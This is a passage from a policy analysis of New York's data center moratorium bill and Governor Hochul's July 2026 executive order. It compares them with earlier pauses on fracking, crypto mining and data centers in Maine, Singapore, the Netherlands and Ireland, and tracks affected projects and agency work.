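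Economic models produce larger job estimates because they include jobs outside the project itself. A typical model estimates how much of a project's spending goes to local suppliers and workers, then adds the jobs that those people support when they spend their pay. The result depends on how much money stays in the area. At STAMP, construction pay is 2.6 percent of the $19.4 billion cost, while most of the rest would buy servers and other equipment, much of it made elsewhere. A model that treated the whole sum as local spending would greatly overstate the local benefit.

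Such models also tend to assume that the workers would otherwise be idle. That is reasonable when many electricians are out of work, but not when contractors are competing for them. In that case, the data center would take some of its workers from other projects, and pausing it would free them for those projects.

Official forecasts of the cost of tax breaks can be as unreliable as promises of jobs. Ohio's exemption cost about twelve times the official estimate in 2025. The cost grows with every server a company buys, and STAMP's tax breaks nearly doubled between February and March 2026 without adding any permanent jobs. Capping the exemption's total value would protect New York from such increases, and GCEDC could write a cap into its agreement with Stream without waiting for the Legislature.

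## What earlier pauses led to

Opponents of the bill fear that a one-year freeze would become permanent, and supporters expect it to produce better rules. New York has paused two other industries since 2008. Its pause on a type of gas drilling ended in a ban, while its pause on certain cryptocurrency mines expired on schedule without producing any rules. Singapore, the Netherlands and Ireland have paused data centers, and Maine nearly did in 2026.

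### New York's fracking ban

High-volume hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, releases gas from shale by forcing water, sand and chemicals into the rock. In July 2008 Governor David Paterson told the state Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) to update its 1992 environmental review of gas drilling to cover the method. DEC withheld permits for these wells during the review, which created a moratorium without a vote.

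In 2010 the Legislature voted to pause fracking permits until May 15, 2011. Governor Paterson vetoed the bill that December because it would also have stopped conventional drilling. He instead ordered that permits for large horizontal wells wait while the Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) revised its review. The Legislature's pause would have expired within months unless lawmakers renewed it, but the wait for the review had no fixed end date. DEC never issued a permit for high-volume fracking.

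For several years the state seemed to be heading toward regulating fracking. The Post-Journal reports that DEC's 2011 revision would have allowed fracking with dozens of new wastewater controls, but would have barred it in and near the watersheds that supply New York City and Syracuse. DEC proposed matching regulations a few weeks later. In 2012 it asked the state health department to look at the risks, and in 2013 the proposed regulations lapsed because DEC missed the state's legal deadline for completing them.

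On December 17, 2014, six weeks after Governor Andrew Cuomo won re-election, the health department recommended against fracking because too much about its health effects was uncertain. DEC formally prohibited high-volume fracking in June 2015, and the Legislature wrote the ban into law in the April 2020 budget.

The Post-Journal's dates are correct, but its editorial starts in 2011 and does not date the ban that Cuomo signed. Readers could easily confuse that ban, a 2020 statute, with the 2015 ban, which was DEC's decision. A later administration could have tried to reverse DEC's decision with a new review, but since 2020 it would have needed the Legislature to act. The health recommendation came almost six and a half years after Paterson's instruction, and the statute came more than five years after that.

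The drilling pause is the best evidence for the fear that a pause can become permanent. No one had to extend a deadline, because drillers could not get permits until DEC acted. The data center bill's pause, by contrast, has a fixed end.

The pause did not lead to better drilling rules either, because the detailed ones DEC wrote never took effect. Whether a ban was better than those rules depends mainly on how much health risk the state should have accepted.

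Companies meanwhile drilled thousands of wells in Pennsylvania, which has the same shale. They would have drilled many of them anyway, and gas prices fell by more than half between 2008 and 2012, which made New York's gas less attractive. That gas is still in the ground, so a future Legislature could let companies extract it, but a data center that opened in Pennsylvania because of a pause would be unlikely to move to New York later.

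### The pause on cryptocurrency mining

Anna Kelles, who introduced the first data center moratorium bill with Krueger, had also sponsored a 2022 pause on some cryptocurrency mines. The Legislature passed it that June, and Hochul signed it on November 22, two weeks after she won election.

The law applied to "proof-of-work" mining, in which computers compete to solve puzzles and earn coins. The puzzles get harder as more computers join, so mining uses a lot of electricity. For two years, DEC could not issue new air permits to fossil-fuel power plants that supplied such mines directly, or renew existing permits if renewal would increase the mining. Mines that bought power from the grid could still open.

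The law also required DEC to study the whole industry's electricity use, emissions, water use and effects on health and the economy. Earthjustice gives two deadlines for the study in the same press release, November 2023 and the end of the pause a year later. DEC missed both. NYS DEC (2024) announced what the study would cover, called its final scope, in April 2024, more than sixteen months into the pause. When the pause ended that November, there was still no draft of the study.

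In late August 2025, about 33 months after Hochul signed the law, Arnold & Porter's *Cryptic No More* (2025) described a draft that DEC had recently published. The public had until September 25 to comment, and DEC does not appear to have published a final version since. If DEC worked at the same speed on data centers after a December 2026 signature, its draft would appear around September 2029, about 15 months after the bill's June 2028 deadline for the final report.

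The draft was also based on little data. DEC found public information on only 11 mining operations, which did not have to report how much electricity they used. It therefore assumed that all of them did proof-of-work mining at full capacity, and estimated their emissions at three million metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, which is closer to an upper limit than a measurement. DEC could have just as little data for its data center report.

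DEC listed nonbinding options for lawmakers and local governments, including disclosure of energy sources, a requirement to use zero-emission power, and a ban. It also suggested requiring mines to use less power when the grid was strained.

Two predictions about the pause were wrong. The Legislature let it lapse, so it did not become permanent, and it did not lead to better rules. The pause may have helped opponents of mining most in a dispute over Greenidge, a gas-fired plant on Seneca Lake that mined bitcoin. DEC had refused to renew the plant's air permit in June 2022, before the pause began. Earthjustice's *Another Decision Upholds Denial of Cryptominer Greenidge Generation’s Air Permit* reports that a later ruling upheld the refusal and found that both the pause and the required study supported it.

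Greenidge kept operating after the state paused crypto mining in 2022, and eventually agreed with the state to cut its emissions. Misdary (2026), in *Upstate NY crypto mine seeks to become data center*, reports that the company has renamed itself Vulcan. It wants to turn the 107 MW site into a data center, the kind of facility the state paused in 2026, and draw another 200 MW from the grid.

The 2022 law also did not prevent a large increase in mining at a gas plant in North Tonawanda, near Buffalo. The plant ran at no more than 4 percent of its yearly capacity before the mining company Digihost bought it. Earthjustice says the plant began burning gas around the clock in early 2023, and that Digihost told DEC to expect 312,000 tons of greenhouse gases a year. That is more than twice what the plant had emitted in the previous seven years combined. The city council adopted its own two-year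 moratorium in July 2024, four months before the state moratorium expired.

There is little evidence on whether the pause drove mining companies out of New York. The pause covered so few sites that its effect would be hard to separate from swings in the price of bitcoin.

### Maine's veto and the mill in Jay

Maine's bill would have stopped state and local permits for data centers of 20 MW or more until November 1, 2027. A 13-member council would have reported by February 1, 2027, according to the veto letter from the Office of the Governor of Maine (2026). Legislators would have had nine months to use the findings before permits resumed, whereas under New York's bill permits could resume six months before the final report is due. Maine's legislators also set aside a small amount of money. NHPR's *Maine Legislature passes first in the nation ban on data centers* (2026) puts the council's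 cost at $95,000.

Maine's moratorium bill passed the House 79 to 62 and the Senate 21 to 13 (Insurance Journal, *Maine Legislature Approves First State Moratorium on Big Data Centers*, 2026). Those majorities were "well short" of the two-thirds needed to override a veto (Bloomberg Government, *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium*, 2026).

Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill on April 24, 2026, because it had no exemption for a $550 million data center in a closed paper mill in Jay. She wrote that the project was under contract, had received several permits, and would create more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones. The developer, Tony McDonald, said construction would begin in July and told the Sun Journal that his team already had every permit it needed to build the 82 MW project. If so, a freeze on new permits might have done the project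 little direct harm.

Seven weeks after the veto, the project stopped anyway. Connecticut Public's *Developer halts plans for data center at former Jay paper mill* (2026) reports that Sentinel Data Centers, which was supposed to run the site, told McDonald's company it would not go ahead "at this point". The town manager did not give Sentinel's reasons.

The headline of Bruns's article *Maine*, in a magazine for companies choosing sites, cites resistance to data centers as the cause. That may be partly right, because a public fight over a moratorium can worry investors even if the governor vetoes it. But other data centers planned for rural Maine had failed for simpler reasons. The Bangor Daily News (2025) reported that a 60 MW project at a former mill in Millinocket failed because the site could not supply enough power for the AI customer the developer wanted. Maine was not considering a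 statewide pause when the developer announced the project in 2021.

Another developer considered a site of 50 to 200 MW near Houlton, in the north of the state, but gave up because of inadequate infrastructure and the moratorium then moving through the legislature, according to The County's *Developer scraps idea for southern Aroostook data center*. This is direct evidence that even a proposed pause can discourage a project, although the inadequate infrastructure might have stopped this one anyway.

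If Mills had signed the bill, opponents would almost certainly have blamed it for the loss of the Jay data center. The episode suggests that New York's pause would not necessarily be to blame for every project canceled there, and that developers' start dates can be unreliable. The evidence of local enthusiasm also deserves some skepticism. Mills cited letters from the town, county commissioners and regional chamber of commerce, but O'Connor (2026), in *Jay data center developer sought to give Janet Mills ‘cover’*, reports that a developer had solicited local letters to help her justify the veto. Still, the town had worked on the project for two years, so its support was probably real.

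The developer then revived the project. On November 9, Valigra (2026), in *Developer revives data center plan for old Maine paper mill*, reported new permit applications for the site. They were for an amended site permit and an air emissions license, according to the *Sentinel* page in the trade directory Baxtel. A headline on that page again names Sentinel as a partner, but the directory still lists the project as withdrawn, so it is unclear who would operate it. The new applications suggest that the plan has changed since McDonald said he had all his permits.

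McDonald may need the next governor's goodwill. The day after she won the November election, Hannah Pingree said Jay shouldn't be a data center "testing ground" (Valigra, 2026, *Hannah Pingree says Jay shouldn’t be data center ‘testing ground’*). His company planned a December 10 open house to answer residents' questions, according to The Maine Monitor's *Jay Select Board updated on plans for three large-scale projects*.

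Prism (2026) describes Maine communities drawing up their own moratoriums in response to the veto, including the town of Warren, which scheduled a vote for July. Developers now have to watch for moratoriums in each town, instead of facing one statewide pause with a known end.

Maine will still get its study, from an advisory council that Mills created. The co-chairs come from the state's energy and environment departments. The council began meeting in June and should report to legislators in early January 2027, about a month sooner than the vetoed bill required. Its tasks include finding gaps in the existing environmental rules, according to State of Maine's *Maine Data Center Advisory Council to Convene on June 3*. If the report is on time and useful, it will weaken the argument that a state has to stop issuing permits in order to study data centers. Legislators would still have to turn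 the findings into rules before too many projects got permits, though Maine has far fewer proposals than New York.

### Singapore

Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 without setting an end date. It has little land and almost no room for wind or solar farms, and data centers were using about 7 percent of its electricity by 2020.

Singapore began allowing new data centers again in 2022, but made companies compete for a small amount of capacity. Applicants had to show they would use electricity efficiently and benefit the economy. For every 100 units of electricity that reached the computers, cooling and other equipment could use no more than 30. In 2023 the government chose four proposals totaling about 80 MW, or roughly 6 percent of the capacity already operating. A year later it announced plans for at least 300 MW more, with further capacity for operators that used green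 energy.

Singapore's experience supports Garofalo and Adelson's point about bargaining power better than any American case does. Companies badly wanted to be in one of Asia's main business and network hubs, so the government could choose among them and impose conditions. New York has much less leverage over the large data centers proposed upstate, because most of them could be built elsewhere.

Singapore's experience is also the best evidence that a pause moves investment. Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait, had about 10 MW of data centers in 2021 and several hundred megawatts within about four years, with far more planned. The timing and the short distance make it likely that Singapore's restrictions caused a good part of this growth, although cheap land and electricity would have drawn some developers to Johor anyway and the AI boom increased demand everywhere. Some of the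 problems moved too, and Johor's officials later began rejecting projects because of the strain on water and power.

New York's pause would last a third as long and have an end date, so it should push away fewer projects. A company that can wait a year may prefer that to starting again in Pennsylvania, particularly if it has already bought land.

### Amsterdam and the Netherlands

Amsterdam and the neighboring municipality of Haarlemmermeer stopped approving new data centers in July 2019 because the buildings were taking up scarce land and straining the local grid. The municipalities gave themselves a year to write a policy and finished on time.

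From the summer of 2020, Amsterdam allowed new data centers only in certain districts and limited how much power they could add by 2030. It also set efficiency standards and wanted operators to make their waste heat available for warming homes. Companies could build again, but on fewer sites and under more conditions. This is the clearest example of a short pause producing rules. The municipalities controlled land use, so they could apply the results of their work directly to planning decisions. DEC could not do that with most of the subjects it would study.

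The policy did not last, however. The region's grid became so congested that by 2025 Amsterdam was refusing new data centers except those it had already agreed to. The first pause may have made that decision easier, but the shortage of grid capacity is enough to explain it.

The Dutch government was stricter with the largest sites. In February 2022, after a public outcry over a huge data center Meta planned in the town of Zeewolde, it announced a nine-month stop on new hyperscale data centers, defined as sites covering more than 10 hectares (about 25 acres) and drawing at least 70 MW. Later, while public opposition was strong, it made the restriction permanent for nearly the whole country, except parts of two northern municipalities that already had such sites.

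It is hard to tell how much investment the Netherlands lost. Meta dropped the Zeewolde project, but other operators kept building under permits they already had. The crowded grid would have held back growth in any case.

### Dublin

Data center developers in Ireland faced a pause in practice, though the country never declared a moratorium or passed a law requiring one. In November 2021 its energy regulator told grid companies to favor data centers in places with spare capacity and those that could supply their own power or cut their use when asked. The grid operator then said it did not expect to accept new applications around Dublin until 2028.

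The restriction in Ireland applied to new connections but not to contracts that data centers already held. Data centers' share of the country's metered electricity rose from 14 percent in 2021 to 22 percent in 2024 as they filled buildings and used more of the power they had reserved. New York should expect a similar but smaller increase, since the bill exempts data centers that are operating or already under construction.

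In December 2025 the regulator replaced the informal pause with a new connection policy. A new data center must have generators or batteries, on site or nearby, that can match its demand and also supply the electricity market. It must eventually match 80 percent of its yearly use with renewable electricity generated in Ireland. The regulator took four years to set these demanding conditions, which address the power shortage that caused the pause. New York's bill leaves that problem largely to the PSC.

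The shortage in Dublin probably sent some investment abroad, but London, Frankfurt and Amsterdam had grid problems of their own, so companies had few easy alternatives nearby. Several developers tried to stay by burning gas on site for power. If New York restricted grid connections without limiting on-site generation, developers there could do the same.

### End dates, studies and political support

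The table leaves out Maine because its pause never took effect.

| Pause | Stated end date | Actual length | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, fracking | No | About 6½ years to the health recommendation | Ban |
| New York, cryptocurrency mining | Yes | 2 years | Late draft study, no new rules |
| Singapore | No | About 3 years | Small quotas with efficiency rules |
| Amsterdam area | Yes | 1 year | Zones, limits on power and efficiency rules |
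| Netherlands, hyperscale | Yes | 9 months planned | Permanent restriction in most of the country |
| Dublin | No | About 4 years | Duty to provide backup power and buy renewables |

The pauses without an end date all lasted at least three years. Amsterdam's pause and New York's cryptocurrency pause ended when their governments had said they would. An end date seems to matter because the pause then expires if officials do nothing. But governments may also set dates when they expect the work to be quick, so the date may not be the only reason these pauses ended on time. The Dutch government set an end date for its restriction on hyperscale sites but then made the restriction permanent.

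Several American proposals have no firm end date. The Rockefeller Institute lists 14 states that had considered moratoriums by June 2026. Minnesota's proposed moratorium would last until the state's utility commission submitted a report, and South Carolina's until legislators adopted a "comprehensive oversight framework". Either could last a very long time if legislators or officials were slow or could not agree.

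Mitch Jones of Food & Water Watch told Prism that the stronger moratoriums last longer and require detailed studies, which officials should not rush. Earlier pauses only partly support this. DEC had two years to study cryptocurrency mining and did not finish a draft, while Amsterdam wrote a usable policy in one. The extra year did not help New York, probably because DEC faced no consequences for being late and the study did not have to end in a decision.

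Funding may also have mattered. A month before the cryptocurrency pause expired, Earthjustice's Liz Moran urged Hochul to make sure DEC had the resources to complete its study. Maine's $95,000 would have paid for a council's work but not for much original research, such as measuring noise or modeling the grid. New York's study would cover far more, and the Legislature could pay for it in the budget due on April 1, 2027. A specific sum in that budget for staff and consultants would be a better sign than the deadline that DEC will finish on time.

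Political support helps explain why the pauses on fracking and cryptocurrency mining ended so differently. Fracking threatened drinking water across much of the state and had organized opponents in many towns. Few New Yorkers lived near a power plant that mined bitcoin, so legislators faced little pressure to extend that pause. Data centers are closer to fracking in this respect, because the moratorium is popular and developers have proposed sites from the Niagara frontier to Albany. But unlike the gas industry's supporters in 2014, data centers' supporters include construction unions with influence among the Democrats who run the state.

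The bill's legal design is much closer to that of the cryptocurrency law. Both have a fixed end date, assign the study to the same agency, and call for recommendations that no one has to adopt. If that similarity matters most, permits will resume on time and the study will be late. If the politics matter more, legislators could extend the pause or replace it with tighter limits, as the Dutch government did. These cases don't show which outcome is more likely.

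Six pauses are too few to show a reliable pattern, and they differ in important ways. Singapore is a city-state that can decide national policy and land use together. Developers can move a planned data center elsewhere, unlike a shale gas deposit. The six are also well known, and a pause that ended quietly after a town changed its zoning would be easy to overlook. Brookings counts at least 100 American localities that have approved data center pauses. These would make a much better sample, but most are too recent to have results.

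Amsterdam's first pause is the most similar to New York's in length and subject. Its success depended on the same officials having a deadline, a limited set of questions and the power to write the rules. In New York, the Public Service Commission comes closest to having all three, but only on electricity rates. On water, noise and the choice of sites, someone would still have to turn the Department of Environmental Conservation's findings into rules, and the cryptocurrency study has not yet led to any rules.

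## The governor's order and what the pause has shown so far

Governor Hochul signed Executive Order No. 62 at an event in Brooklyn on July 14, 2026, nearly six weeks after the Legislature passed the bill. The order took effect that day and made New York the first state to pause permits for large data centers. It has been in effect for almost five months, which is a short time to test either side's predictions because these projects take years to plan.

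### What the order stops

DEC must put aside applications to build or expand data centers that use, or could use, 50 MW or more. The order counts facilities on the same site or on adjoining sites together, according to *New York State E.O. 62*, a section-by-section summary from the newsletter ISOC LIVE. So a developer can't avoid the order by splitting a 90 MW campus into two neighboring buildings. DEC may also refuse to treat an application as complete until the applicant states in writing whether it is for a data center.

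During the pause, local governments can still issue their own permits, and projects that already have every permit can continue, as Construction Dive reported. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026) overstates the pause by saying that no large data centers could be built in the state for up to a year.

The order gives the main study to the Department of Public Service (DPS), which staffs the PSC, while the bill would give it to DEC.

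| | The order | The bill |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest data center paused | 50 MW | 20 MW |
| Approvals paused | Discretionary DEC approvals | All new DEC approvals |
| Projects exempt because of their progress | DEC had found the application complete before July 14, 2026 | Construction had started by the day of signing |
| Exempt uses | Manufacturing, research, education and medical care | Research at facilities that public research institutions control |
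| End of the pause | When DPS submits its final study and findings | One year after signing |
| Who could end it early | The governor | The Legislature, by passing another law |
| Rules that outlast the pause | None directly | Rates, renewable power, wages, hearings and host-community benefits |

The order and the bill would each stop some projects that the other allows. A developer who broke ground in June with an incomplete DEC application has to wait under the order but would be exempt from the bill's pause. A developer whose application was complete in July but who hasn't started building is exempt from the order. The bill would stop that project if DEC still hadn't issued the permit when Hochul signed the bill.

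The order's exemption for research is much wider than the bill's, because it does not require a public institution to control the facility. The exemption also names Empire AI, whose status under the bill is uncertain. A company that trains AI models could try to call its data center a research facility. TeraWulf has already tried something similar under the zoning code of Lansing, the Cayuga Lake town where it wants to build. The town's zoning appeals board did not accept that the project was a scientific research facility but later let it count as "general processing", according to Rochester Beacon's *Data center opponents see executive order as partial win* (2026).

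Hochul's office promised a pause of "up to one year" in the press release that Orleans Hub printed. But Greenberg Traurig's *New York Executive Order Pauses Discretionary Data Center Permitting* explains that the order keeps permits on hold until DPS submits its final study and findings, and ISOC LIVE's summary lists no final date. If the study is late, Hochul will have to lift the pause without it or let the pause run past a year. City Journal called the bill's pause open-ended, but that description fits the order's pause better.

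The order is also legally weaker than the bill would be. Hochul or a later governor could withdraw it in a day. An executive order cannot repeal the deadlines that state permit law sets for DEC, so an applicant kept waiting could argue in court that DEC must still meet them. A statute that barred DEC from issuing permits would be much harder to challenge on that ground.

### What the order asks of state agencies

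Apart from the pause, the order mostly tells agencies to study things, write guidance or consider new rules.

The order requires DPS to study data centers' effects on energy demand, water, air quality, noise and disadvantaged communities. It does not list farmland or public subsidies, which the bill would require DEC to examine. DPS must also review how utilities estimate the effect of a large new customer on the grid. DEC has a year to report on whether its rules for water withdrawals account for the water that data centers and other large users take.

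Empire State Development (ESD), the state's economic development agency, must publish a Community Investment Framework to guide towns negotiating with developers. It will include a formula for setting a starting point in those negotiations. DLA Piper points out that towns may ignore the guidance, whereas the bill would require large data centers to pay for local benefits. The guidance could still help a volunteer town board that has never negotiated with such a large company.

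DPS must also consider a New York Grid Acceleration Fund, which data centers might have to pay into for grid improvements, new clean power and an insurance pool that protects other customers when a developer cancels a project. Some of these ideas are better than the bill's rules. DPS may consider making data centers pay for new clean power plants, whereas the bill would also accept power from existing ones. An insurance pool could protect other customers even if a utility's only large data center closed. But DPS only has to consider these ideas and could reject them all.

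The order justifies the pause by citing nearly 12 GW of data center requests in NYISO's queue. That figure, like Kelles's similar one, appears to include factories and other large customers.

### Why Hochul acted on her own

In late May, Hochul said a moratorium was not necessarily a statewide matter. As the Legislature prepared to vote, the Washington Examiner's *New York on track to pass yearlong data center ban* reported that she had suggested leaving data center decisions to local governments.

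Hochul's staff told Axios that she chose an order to move as quickly as possible, and that the bill raised more complicated policy questions that needed further negotiation. Speed alone is a poor explanation, since the bill would also take effect the day she signed it. The two reasons make more sense together, because she could get the bill's pause only by accepting its permanent rules or first agreeing on changes to them. No agreement was public by early December.

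Issuing an order also let Hochul choose the terms. She raised the threshold to 50 MW and left out the renewable-energy quotas and wage rules that business groups object to. The law firm Hodgson Russ wrote in *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S* that she seemed to be trying to balance future development against residents' concerns about energy and the environment.

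Hochul justified the order by pointing to the harm data centers might do. *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (King, 2026) reports that she said at the signing, "The bottom line is progress shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill", and also cited water and noise. Electricity bills are a good reason for the state to act, but they were an equally good reason in May, so they don't explain why she changed her mind. The order keeps part of her earlier position, since towns can still refuse a data center and get help with bargaining, but a town that wants one has to wait for the state.

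On July 20, Hochul promoted the order in a discussion with residents and local leaders at the town hall in Tonawanda, near Buffalo, where a developer has proposed a $2 billion data center, according to WKBW's *Hochul highlights data center moratorium amid proposal to bring $2B facility* (2026).

### Reactions to the order

President Trump called the order a "terrible decision" and told New York to reverse it immediately. He predicted that projects would go to Texas, Florida, Alabama and Arizona, and called the taxes and jobs there "LIQUID GOLD". Hochul replied that in that case New Yorkers deserved "more than scraps", according to The Next Web's *Trump calls New York's data centre pause a 'terrible decision'* (2026). The article adds that Trump cannot lift Hochul's order, and that his own order against state AI laws left data center zoning to the states.

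Developers who left New York to escape uncertainty would also face some in Texas and Arizona, both on Trump's list of destinations. Texas froze approvals in August for data centers seeking grid connections, and Arizona had suspended its main tax break for data centers two weeks before Trump wrote. Neither state has barred new data centers.

The investor Bill Ackman complained that China was not adopting moratoriums, an objection the R Street Institute and Senator Fetterman also made. Business groups and unions objected too, but the Post-Journal's editors thought the pause reasonable for now. The order has no permanent rules, so City Journal's complaints about those in the bill do not apply to it.

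Environmental groups welcomed the order but wanted the bill as well. In the Alliance for a Green Economy's *Governor Hochul Signs First In Nation Pause on Data Center Permits*, director Jessica Azulay called the order a "necessary and welcome first step" and urged Hochul to sign the bill. Earthjustice thought the order would protect New Yorkers best in combination with the bill. The order covers nearly all the large projects the two groups were fighting.

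Kenneth Wolkin, president of FLX Strong, a group opposing the Lansing data center, told the Rochester Beacon that it was "disappointing" to get an order in place of the bill. Gonzalez told Axios that she was "really supportive" of Hochul's approach and had worked with the governor's office on it. Her support is understandable, because the order stopped the largest projects months before the bill could have. But it also left the bill's supporters with less leverage, since Hochul can now veto the bill without letting permitting for those projects resume.

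### What has happened to the projects

The order covers several well-known proposals, but most of them faced other obstacles too.

| Project | Reported size or cost | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| STAMP, Genesee County | 500 MW | The land sale was still going ahead in July; local officials had not approved the project by November 11 |
| Lansing, Cayuga Lake | 138 to 400 MW | TeraWulf says its expectations have not changed |
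| Massena | 635 MW | The town board rejected a local pause in September |
| Town of Tonawanda | $2 billion | The developer reported a temporary delay in June, before the order |
| East Fishkill, Hudson Valley | 1,000 MW | The town adopted a three-year pause before anyone had applied to build |

TeraWulf says the order does not affect the local review of its Lansing project and will not stop it. Kerri Langlais, the company's chief strategy officer, told the Rochester Beacon that it had always planned a "long-term, multi-year development". Allison DeSario of No Data Center FLX, another group opposing the project, replied that the company had no permits and had not even given the planning board a full plan. Both may be right. The order delays any discretionary DEC permit for a data center of that size, but the company would lose no time if it didn't need one until late 2027. TeraWulf is also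 considering generating power on site, and a fuel-burning plant would need DEC air permits.

In Massena, North Country Colocation Services wants to build a data center that would draw power equal to about 70 percent of the output of the nearby Moses-Saunders Dam. The town board voted 3 to 2 against a six-month moratorium after more than an hour of public comment, according to New York Almanack's *Officials Clear Path for Controversial Massena Data Center* (2026). A group from Akwesasne, the neighboring Mohawk community, has led the opposition. The vote avoids a local pause, but the project still can't get DEC approval while the governor's order is in force.

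The order could easily get credit or blame for delays it did not cause. Kassahun (2026), in *Developer*, reported the Tonawanda project's delay at the beginning of June, almost six weeks before Hochul acted. Pressure from residents produced East Fishkill's three-year pause, according to Food & Water Watch's *Local Activists Highlight East Fishkill Data Center Fight* (2026). That pause could easily outlast the state's.

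Local pauses can also have large gaps. Orangetown, north of New York City, adopted one on August 25, but it does not cover a second data center from the company DataBank that was already before the planning board. *Hudson Valley residents dissatisfied with data center moratorium* (Guerra, 2026) describes residents' frustration with the moratorium.

There is no public sign so far that the order has made any developer cancel a New York project, move it to another state or shrink it below 50 MW. This is weak evidence that the pause is harmless, because a company that drops New York from its list of possible sites doesn't have to announce it, and developers still waiting for local approval have little reason to give up over a state permit they could not yet use. The best test would be a project that lacked only its DEC permits on July 14, but none of the five in the table clearly fits.

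Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) valued the affected development at $10 billion the day Hochul signed the order. The basis for that figure is unclear, but it is at most the value of some projects that might have to wait. It cannot be the cost of all the projects waiting for state permits, because STAMP alone would cost $19.4 billion by its developer's latest estimate. "Halting" is also too strong, since the order did not stop construction that already had its permits.

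Many of those projects might have had to wait even without the governor's order. The Next Web reports that local opposition delayed or blocked at least 75 American data center projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026.

It is also unclear whether anyone has sued over the order. Opponents of the Lansing data center have gone to court, but they are challenging the town's zoning decision.

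### What the agencies have done

The order set deadlines of 60 and 90 days for some of the work and a year for DEC's report on water.

| Task | Agency | Deadline | Known progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community Investment Framework | ESD | September 12, 2026 | ESD had posted an outline by July 14 |
| Working group on grid connections | DPS | September 12, 2026 | Unclear |
| Report on how utilities study large customers | DPS | October 12, 2026 | Unclear |
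| Environmental study | DPS | None in the order; Hochul's office said up to a year | The PSC proposed an outline on September 17 |
| Report on water withdrawals | DEC | July 14, 2027 | Not yet due |
| Grid Acceleration Fund | DPS | None | No decision known |

The environmental study matters most, because the pause depends on it. The proposed outline took two months. DPS still has to finalize the outline, publish a draft, hold a hearing, answer public comments and issue the final study with its findings. When DEC studied cryptocurrency mining, it took about sixteen months to go from a final outline to a draft. At that speed, DPS would not publish even a draft before January 2028.

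DPS has some advantages that DEC lacked. It already had an open proceeding on large customers, and it oversees the utilities that hold much of the electricity data. Hochul has also promised a result within a year, so a delay would embarrass her. A final study by July 2027 is possible, but it would be unusually fast, and developers would be unwise to plan on it.

The order's main purpose was to give the state time to write new standards for data centers. The public record so far contains some agency work but none of those standards.

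### The bill since the summer

On July 13, the day before the order, environmental and community groups wrote to Hochul asking her to sign the bill immediately. On August 4, three weeks after the order, Rockland County legislators gathered with residents at a Little League field beside a data center to urge her to sign, according to Food & Water Watch's *Rockland County Legislature Urges Gov. Hochul To Sign AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

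Gonzalez and Food & Water Watch spent August on a "Stop Data Centers" tour of 14 places with large data centers or proposals for them. At the East Fishkill stop, Food & Water Watch argued that Hochul had to sign the bill to protect New Yorkers after her own pause expired. The group also said incorrectly that the bill would require project labor agreements with construction unions, a mistake City Journal made too.

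About 200 people rallied in Lansing at the end of the summer, according to *Pressure builds on Hochul to sign broader data center bill* (2026). The article says Hochul has until December 31 to decide and that the bill will die if she does nothing. That is generally how Albany works, but she could decide in January if the Legislature sends her the bill late.

On December 2, Gonzalez spoke at another rally. Dalban said that day that the bill was still making its way to the governor's desk. Hochul had not signed or vetoed it, and no text of a chapter amendment was public. In July, Gonzalez had expected the negotiations to produce clearer guidelines for public hearings. These would be useful because the bill doesn't make clear whether a project already under construction would need a hearing.

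Hodgson Russ predicted in July that Hochul would probably veto the bill by the end of the year because she had issued her own order. That was reasonable, but the order has also made the bill easier to sign. The largest projects are already waiting, so the bill would now delay them much less than it would have in June.

### What the bill would add to the existing pause

A bill signed in mid-December would add about five months to the wait for data centers of 50 MW or more, such as the one at STAMP, if the order's pause ended in July 2027. It would add nothing if DPS took until December 2027 or later. Only data centers from 20 MW up to 50 MW would face a full extra year.

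It is hard to know how many projects are in that smaller range. Most of the data centers in NYISO's queue are probably well above it, but the queue may not include all the smaller ones.

The bill's main addition is therefore its permanent rules. The PSC could create separate electricity rates without the bill, and its staff are already working on the question. Renewable power quotas, wage rules for private projects and a duty to fund benefits for host communities are much less likely without a new law. A statute would also keep these rules in force if the next governor cared less about data centers.

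A chapter amendment could remove the bill's pause but keep its rules. The governor's order would still pause the largest projects. That would probably satisfy the Pipe Trades but not the Business Council. Supporters of the bill would lose the pause on smaller data centers and would have to trust Hochul not to lift her order too soon.

Neither the bill nor the order would end the sales-tax exemptions that Hochul wants to repeal. TeraWulf relies on a law from 2000 that exempts equipment for internet data centers. DeSario told the Rochester Beacon that the company had paid no sales tax on its facilities in Niagara County, where it is expanding. Only the Legislature, which returns in January, can repeal that law.
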